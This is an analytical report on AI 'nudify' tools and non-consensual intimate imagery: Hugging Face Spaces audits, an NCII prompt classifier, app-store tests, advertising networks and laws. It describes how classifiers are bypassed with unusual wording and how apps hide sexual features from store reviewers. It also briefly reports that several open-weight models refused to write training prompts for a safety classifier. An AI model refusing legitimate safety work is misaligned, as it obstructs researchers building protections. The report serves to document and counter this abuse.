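| Undressing or sexualising the person in the picture | 83% | Sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% | Requests to undress or sexualise a person | 622 |
| Sexual and about a minor | 6.7% | Sexual requests | 53 |
| About a recognisable person, such as a celebrity | 3.6% | All requests | 39 |

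The 53 requests about minors make up 4.9% of all requests. A technical note from the same group, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), gives "up to 4.5%", which seems to mean 4.5% of all requests, or about 49. Neither document explains the small difference.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because Spaces that advertise nudity presumably attract even more sexual requests. That is reasonable for those Spaces but not for image editing in general, because people whom ChatGPT has turned away have a reason to try an unknown tool, while someone who wants to remove a background can do it almost anywhere. The researchers deliberately recorded no accounts or addresses, so they cannot tell how many people sent the requests, and a user who got an error message may have reworded the same request several times. It is also unclear how many of the photographs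 showed real people.

Even with these doubts, the experiment records what users want from a tool, which researchers who study model hosts usually have to guess. The requests were overwhelmingly about women who were not famous.

### An automatic test for Spaces

Critics of the audit argued that Hugging Face could not moderate Spaces because each one runs its author's own code. In August 2026 AI Forensics responded with a program that tests Spaces automatically. It submits a photograph with a request to undress the person, then checks whether the result is sexually explicit and whether it still shows the same person.

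Explicitness alone is not enough, because people can make sexual pictures of invented characters, or of themselves. A tool that replaces the person in the photograph with an imaginary nude stranger has not made NCII of that person. A tool that keeps the face but only changes the colour of a coat hasn't either. The danger is in tools that do both:

able to make NCII = (output is explicit) and (similarity of the two faces ≥ threshold)

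Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest using the face recognition network ArcFace for the second check, to compare the original face with the one in the output. A strict similarity threshold misses fakes that slightly distort the face, while a loose one flags tools that generate someone else's face.

The program can operate many Spaces without a person clicking through each page. Of the 55 image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face listed as most "trending", 83% (about 46) used Gradio, a free toolkit that usually gives a Space an interface other programs can call.

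The test found "multiple" Spaces that could undress people. The note does not give the number tested, how many were flagged or how often the test was wrong, so it shows that automatic testing is possible but not how accurate it is. The note also lists several gaps. A nudity detector may miss degrading pictures in which the person stays dressed, and some users had asked for such pictures. The test cannot catch a tool that makes a celebrity's likeness from a name alone, because there is no uploaded face to compare. A Space's author could also change the code after the Space passes, so Hugging Face would have to repeat the test.

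### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers used and said it was working on it, but that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Senator Maggie Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited these statements, based on reporting by WIRED, in a July 30 letter to the company. She asked which filters it had tried, why they had not worked and how many Spaces it had removed, and requested answers by August 20. The company does not appear to have published a reply. In France, the government's commissioner for children referred the case to the European Commission, the police unit for online crime and the media regulator, according to Loupia (2026) in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*.

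Researchers at Hugging Face have published a classifier that developers can add to a Space. It reads the prompt before the image model runs and estimates the risk that the edit would sexualise the person in the photograph. According to Hugging Face's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1*, the classifier has about 270 million weights, small enough to add little delay or cost. Several large open-weight models refused to write the abusive prompts needed to train it, so the researchers used a version of Grok.

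On 971 test prompts, 70 of them risky, the classifier reached an F1 score of about 0.92. F1 combines missed prompts and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

For example, a classifier that caught 64 of the 70 and wrongly flagged five safe prompts would score 0.92. Hugging Face also reports accuracy of about 99%, but a classifier that labeled every prompt safe would have been right 93% of the time.

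Many of the risky examples were synthetic, and the researchers warn that real prompts will differ. The classifier works mainly in English, but AI Forensics' visitors wrote in 33 languages. Its results vary noticeably with the gender in the prompt, and people can get past it with unusual wording. It doesn't process the photograph, so it can't distinguish a real person from a drawing or determine whether anyone consented.

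The larger weakness is that developers have to choose to use it, and the model card showed 28 downloads in the previous month. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, also optional, came with only 45 of the 1,141 complete models that Wang and colleagues examined, and the makers of eight of those explained how to turn it off.

In November 2026, Hugging Face was still removing individual models after journalists asked about them, this time models for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the company took down one such model but many others remained. By then Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, had announced that it was buying Hugging Face.

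### Storing files and running them

A host that only stores a model sees the file, its description, its uploader and its download count. It can delete the file or ban the uploader, but it never sees a prompt or a picture. It therefore has to judge the model by its name and documentation, so a file called "Test model" can stay up for a long time.

A host that also runs the model can screen requests and pictures, or block a use altogether, as Google did with face-swap training on Colab. Civitai's celebrity filter had many gaps, and Civitai could not have applied it at all to models its users had downloaded.

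Spaces are in between. They run on Hugging Face's machines, but the author's code receives the request and decides what to do with it. One filter for all 1.5 million Spaces would be difficult to build, because an author's code could handle prompts and pictures in any way. Hugging Face could instead test popular image-editing Spaces before recommending them, build a check into Gradio, which it owns, or require authors to use a classifier. Any of these would cover most of what casual visitors use, but would wrongly block some edits. People could still download the models and run them at home, but they would need a suitable graphics card and some idea of how to use it.

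Commercial hosts have fewer excuses, since they choose which models to offer and write the code that runs them. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the restricted models on two services that let paying customers run image models without downloading anything, and 39% of these matched models from the archive. The companies do not publish how often customers use the restricted models.

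## 2023 to 2026: apps, app stores and the law

Apps and websites can make a fake nude of a classmate from a single photograph for a few dollars, and the user does not have to download or understand a model. The businesses behind these services depend on other companies for hosting, payments, advertising and app listings, so they are easier to disrupt than a person running an open-weight model at home. In 2026 Apple and Google removed dozens of such apps, and some governments began to ban the tools as well as the pictures. But many apps that can make these pictures are ordinary photo editors, so they are hard to count and even harder to ban.

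### From a free model to a paid service

The operator of a nudify app builds a web page or app around a model that can already alter photographs. When a customer uploads a photograph, a program gives it to the model with a fixed request and sends back the result, so the customer never sees the model or writes a prompt.

A model that took ten seconds per picture would make 360 pictures an hour on a graphics card rented for $0.33 an hour, so each picture would cost less than a tenth of a cent to compute. Nearly all of what a customer pays therefore goes to other costs, such as advertising, or to profit.

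*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* put the number of these programs at nearly 200 in early 2025. It says they are built on free face-swapping software and explains why two common safeguards don't work against them. A filter for forbidden words in prompts is useless when the customer only uploads a photograph. Labelling the picture as fake does little for the person in it, and many of these tools already add such a label.

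Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, went through 20 popular nudify websites screen by screen in July 2024. Nineteen specialised in undressing women. Half of the sites mentioned that the user should have the consent of the person in the picture, and half offered to show that person in a sexual act. Five sold access through a programming interface to their highest-paying customers, so another business could run its own website on the same service. A regulator who closes one website may leave the underlying service running. Gibson and colleagues uploaded no photographs, for ethical reasons, so they could not check whether the sites delivered what they advertised.

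### Which suppliers can cut off a service

Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated that the nudify websites together earned up to $36 million a year. Ding and colleagues cite the same investigation for how many sites relied on large American companies. The table lists what a service needs and what its operator can do if a supplier refuses to provide it.

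| What the service needs | Who supplies it | What the operator can do if refused |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Developers and model hosts | Keep using the copy it already has |
| Hosting or content delivery | Amazon and Cloudflare, for 62 of 85 sites | Move to another provider |
| Sign-in | Google, for 53 of 85 sites | Ask customers to create a password |
| Payment | Card companies | Take cryptocurrency, which many customers don't use |
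| Customers | Meta's advertising, search engines | Advertise under a new name |
| An app listing | Apple and Google | Send people to a website |

A service can replace any of these, but doing so costs money or drives away customers. Payment and advertising are probably the most useful to cut, because an amateur who wants one picture may not bother to buy cryptocurrency and can't use a site they have never heard of. Payment companies had already forced Civitai to ban models of real people by August 2025, when the attorneys general of 47 American states and territories asked card companies and search engines to act against nudify tools.

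The evidence on advertising is better. In January 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram ads send this nudify site 90 percent of its traffic* described a site that bought advertisements through a series of fake Facebook profiles. Blocking those advertisements would have taken away most of its visitors, at least for a while. But this is only one site, and others may depend less on advertising.

Meta forbids such advertisements but has not kept them out. In June 2025 it announced new detection technology and filed a lawsuit. Researchers counted 4,215 more nudify advertisements in the following three months, according to The Next Web (2026). Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found at least 11,336 between February and September 2026. That is roughly 1,400 a month in the first count and 1,600 in the second, so the number does not seem to have fallen. Meta eventually removed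 85.7% of the advertisements in the second count, but an advertisement removed after a week has already reached people.

Meta also earns money from the agencies that place these advertisements. The Daily Herald reported in July 2026 that one Chinese agency, a major Meta partner, was responsible for about 7,600 advertisements for apps that could put women's faces on naked bodies. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, the report behind that story, notes that the agency claims to produce more than 30,000 advertisements a month. Meta said that partners who break its rules risk fines and termination.

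Cutting off advertising and listings will not affect people who already know where to go. Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) quotes the digital forensics researcher Chad Steel, who says that many teenagers reach these services through messaging apps or directly on their websites. Steel led a survey of 557 American teenagers in which more than half said they had used a nudify tool on a picture of themselves or someone else. In Thorn's 2025 survey, only 2% of young people said they had made a fake nude of another person. Steel's survey also counted pictures of oneself, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it, and I would not treat either figure as settled.

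### What 5.5 billion downloads means

The Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates technology companies, tested the two main app stores in 2026. Its researchers set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two with Apple and two with Google, and turned on parental controls for one account in each store. They searched for 14 terms, downloaded the first 15 apps for each, and tried to use the apps to undress AI-generated pictures of women or put the women's faces on naked bodies. *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (October 19, 2026) reports that the accounts could access 135 nudify apps. According to the analytics firm AppMagic, people had downloaded these apps 5.5 billion times, and the apps had made $3.9 billion in revenue.

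Those totals are too large to describe a trade in fake nudes. The downloads equal two for every three people on Earth, and the revenue is more than 100 times the yearly estimate for nudify websites. The Tech Transparency Project's own earlier test, in April, produced far smaller totals. The project's *Dangerous by Design* describes the test's method, and Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, gives the results.

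| | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search terms | 7 | 14 |
| Apps tested per search | 10 | 15 |
| Nudify apps found | 38 | 135 |
| Downloads | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Revenue | $122 million | $3.9 billion |

Revenue rose 32-fold in six months while the number of apps less than quadrupled, so the apps added in October earned much more on average. In April the researchers had searched for terms such as "undress" and "adult AI". The October search found bigger apps because it added ordinary terms, including "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which lead to some of the most popular apps in the stores. Both stores also blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake" in October, so all the results came from the other terms, most of which describe harmless editing.

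Nobody has published how many of the 135 apps are general-purpose. The definition was also broad enough to include apps that could put a person in a bikini or lingerie, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026). The article also reports that the researchers did not say how many of the apps could produce a full nude, and that Apple objected to the label for some editing apps. The 5.5 billion figure is best read as the reach of apps that will sexualise a photograph on request, not as a measure of how often people used them to do so.

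The apps took in $3.9 billion in revenue, of which Apple and Google take a commission, and much of it probably came from people editing holiday pictures and making videos. Sherman (2026) misquotes this figure in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, writing that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion from nudify apps.

The finding about children is stronger because it doesn't depend on the totals. An app that will undress a woman in a photograph is dangerous in a school even if its other customers use it to remove backgrounds. On Apple's store, parental controls made a large difference: the restricted account reached 24 apps and the unrestricted one 61. On Google's, they did not reduce the number, with the restricted account reaching 51 apps and the unrestricted one 47. The researchers approved downloads from a linked parent account whenever an app's age rating allowed it, so a suspicious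 parent could have refused. But both stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps, and a parent would have had little reason to object to a photo editor rated for 13-year-olds.

By September 28, Apple had removed 25 of the apps and Google six. The removed apps continued to work on the test phones.

### Ordinary apps without a filter

Daffalla and colleagues measured general-purpose apps more carefully. They searched both stores for "face swap", found 420 apps, and tested the 155 that let a user combine any two pictures. In each app, they tried to put four AI-generated faces onto AI-generated nude bodies: a man and a woman with light skin, and a man and a woman with dark skin.

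| Result | Apple (85 apps) | Google (70 apps) |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four swaps | 80% | 59% |
| Allowed some | 8% | 13% |
| Refused all four | 12% | 29% |

No developer described its app as a nudify tool. Of the 16 apps that allowed only some of the swaps, half allowed them only on pictures of people with dark skin, so their nudity filters probably worked less well on those pictures. Neither the more popular apps nor those whose terms of service prohibited abuse were safer than the rest. A store therefore can't identify an unsafe app unless someone tests it.

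Apps can fail this test more easily than the Tech Transparency Project's, because the researchers supplied the naked body. An app that fails has no working nudity filter, but it may be unable to undress anyone. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that store policy may explain the difference between Apple and Google. Google already required apps with generative AI to block forbidden content, while Apple had no specific rule as of May 2026. Most of the apps from Google's store still failed, so its policy did not guarantee a working filter.

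Adding a filter should be practical for most developers. Of the 98 apps whose privacy policies mentioned face data, 81 processed it on a server, where the developer can check each picture before returning it.

### Apps that change after approval

On November 2, 2026, WIRED reported that AI Forensics, the group that had audited Hugging Face, had found a network of apps disguised as hairstyle editors, pet portrait makers, language tutors and workout coaches. When someone opened one, it contacted a server that determined what the person would see. Most people saw the harmless version, but others saw a web page inside the app that offered to make sexual images from their photographs.

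The investigators could not work out all the server's rules, but they found that people who installed an app after clicking a sexually explicit advertisement on Meta's platforms could get the hidden version. People who found the same app by browsing the store got the ordinary one.

Review before listing misses the sexual tool for two reasons. The server hides the tool from people who haven't clicked the advertisement, so a reviewer who installs the app directly doesn't see it. The tool is also on a website, not in the app, so the developer can add it after approval without submitting an update. Reviewers can't reject an app just for loading web pages, because many legitimate apps do so too. Apple told WIRED that these apps had complied with its rules at review and that the developers later replaced the website's content.

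According to the Taiwanese news report *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), the investigators found 444 app records in the network by following the settings of related websites, but the apps were not all in the stores at once. On September 11, 27 were on Google Play and 21 on Apple's store. The investigators also matched more than 84,000 advertisements since January to the network by their wording and other features. This is over seven times Indicator's count for a similar period, but Indicator counted advertisements for websites that openly promised to undress people.

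Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED gave it the network's web addresses. Google had already removed most of the network's apps from its store. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and other items linked to the addresses, and had blocked 209 apps from advertising. The addresses were more useful than the apps' names because one operator can use the same website behind dozens of apps. Stores could look for shared addresses, and could install a sample of approved apps through the apps' advertisements.

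### Apple's new rule

Apple changed its rules on October 16, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the 135 apps. Its guidelines now require apps to prevent and remove non-consensual intimate imagery, including images made with AI. Apple also tightened its ban on hidden or dormant features, which covers apps that change their function after Apple reviews them.

Sherman, who works for the campaign group UltraViolet Action, calls this a minimum and points out that Apple's rules already excluded nudify apps. But a duty to prevent such images could also apply to the face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested. Google's rule, as quoted by 9to5Mac, bans apps that "claim to undress people", which none of those face-swap apps did. How much Apple's change helps depends on whether Apple checks that ordinary editing apps have a working filter, and no repeat of either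 study has yet shown whether it does.

### Laws against making and sharing

A law can forbid making a sexual deepfake, sharing it, hosting it or supplying the tool. Only a ban on making one applies to somebody who runs an open-weight model at home and keeps the pictures private.

England and Wales have such a law. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share a fake intimate image without consent, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created an offence of making one of an adult or asking someone else to make one. The ban on asking matters because many people on deepfake forums request pictures and never use the software themselves. The police are likely to learn of pictures made at home only if the pictures spread, someone reports them, or officers search the computer for another reason.

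Opponents of punishing people for making these images can argue that a picture nobody else sees resembles a private fantasy. Supporters of the offence can reply that files leak, that the maker can threaten to publish them, and that the person depicted never consented. The offence also lets the police act before the picture spreads through a school.

The main American federal law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or fake. It does not cover making the image. Someone who posts a fake made with a home model is therefore as liable as someone who posts one made with an app. The Act defines a fake as an image that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real picture, so obvious fakes may fall outside it, even though they can still humiliate their victims.

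Ding and colleagues criticise the Act for doing nothing about the creation of these images, which leaves victims to find and report them one by one. They say nearly all the states have their own laws, which differ greatly in what they cover. Some forbid "creating" such images without specifying whether the creator is the person who uploaded the photograph, the operator of the app or the developer of the model.

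### The 48-hour removal rule

The Take It Down Act's removal rules, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, took effect in May 2026. A website or app that carries users' posts must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The rules apply however the image was made, including with a nudify app or a model run at home, but they help the victim only once the image is on a public platform.

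It probably doesn't apply to app stores or most face-swap apps either. Daffalla and colleagues explain that Apple and Google don't host the images and only list tools that can make them, and that the face-swap apps they tested had no place to post results.

Critics object that the rule will lead platforms to remove too much. A platform can be penalized for leaving up an illegal image but is protected if it removes a lawful one in good faith. With only 48 hours to decide, a small website may delete anything that someone reports, including a consensual nude or a news photograph. Ding and colleagues note that even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against this kind of abuse, has called the Act unconstitutionally vague and overbroad, with too few safeguards against misuse.

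Defenders reply that a slower process would be useless, since people can copy a picture thousands of times in two days. They can also point out that a request must include a signature and a statement that the image is non-consensual, which should discourage some false reports. Both sides could be right about different cases. Platforms could help settle the matter by publishing how many requests they receive and how many removed pictures they later restore.

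### Laws against supplying the tool

San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024. The sites had received more than 200 million visits, and ten of them had shut down by February 2026, according to Ding and colleagues. They regard the lawsuit as the first in America to target the tools rather than the posted images. It shows that a city can close websites, but not how many customers moved to the remaining ones or to apps.

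In July 2026 the San Francisco city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, according to Tate (2026) in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. Despite the word "ordered" in the headline, a cease-and-desist letter is a demand, not a court order. In May, a coalition of 55 civil society groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, had asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies (EPIC, 2026). In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX over sexualised images made with Grok.

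A case against the stores would be difficult. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, generally protects online platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that this protection may not cover some image-editing apps. In an earlier case, a court refused it to a site for finding flatmates because the site had required users to answer discriminatory questions and so had helped produce the illegal content. An app that has no nudity filter and is marketed with hints that users can make nudes might lose its protection in the same way, though the case against a merely careless app would be weaker.

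Some states have written laws for the tools themselves. Minnesota passed the first state ban on nudify apps in April 2026. A 2025 Arkansas law lets the attorney general sue the provider or developer of a prompt-based image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards and was used to make an illegal deepfake. Such a law could affect developers of open-weight models, and a court would then have to decide whether a safeguard is reasonable if users can delete it after downloading the model.

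The free-expression objection is strongest here, because sexual pictures made with everyone's consent are legal and the same software makes them and the pictures made without consent. Daffalla and colleagues warn that American courts could strike down bans on generating nudes or on software that can do it, and even rules that require filters. They expect Minnesota's law to be a test case. Supporters of a narrow ban can answer that a service that advertises undressing strangers is selling abuse, and that artists would lose little without it. This answer works much better for the 20 websites in Gibson and colleagues' study than for a photo editor that never mentions nudity.

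A provisional addition to the European Union's AI Act, as described by Daffalla and colleagues in May 2026, would prohibit both nudify apps and general image tools that lack measures to stop people from making such pictures. The rule would not require proof of what a developer intended, but regulators would have to decide how good a filter must be, and a cautious developer might block medical pictures, art and consensual images. The British government announced in December 2025 that it would also ban making and supplying nudification tools.

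All of these laws will be hard to enforce abroad. Only three of the 70 Android apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested came from developers in the United States. Regulators can still press Apple or Google to remove a foreign app, so the stores are more useful to them than the developers are. Pressing the stores doesn't help when someone already has an open-weight model on their own computer.
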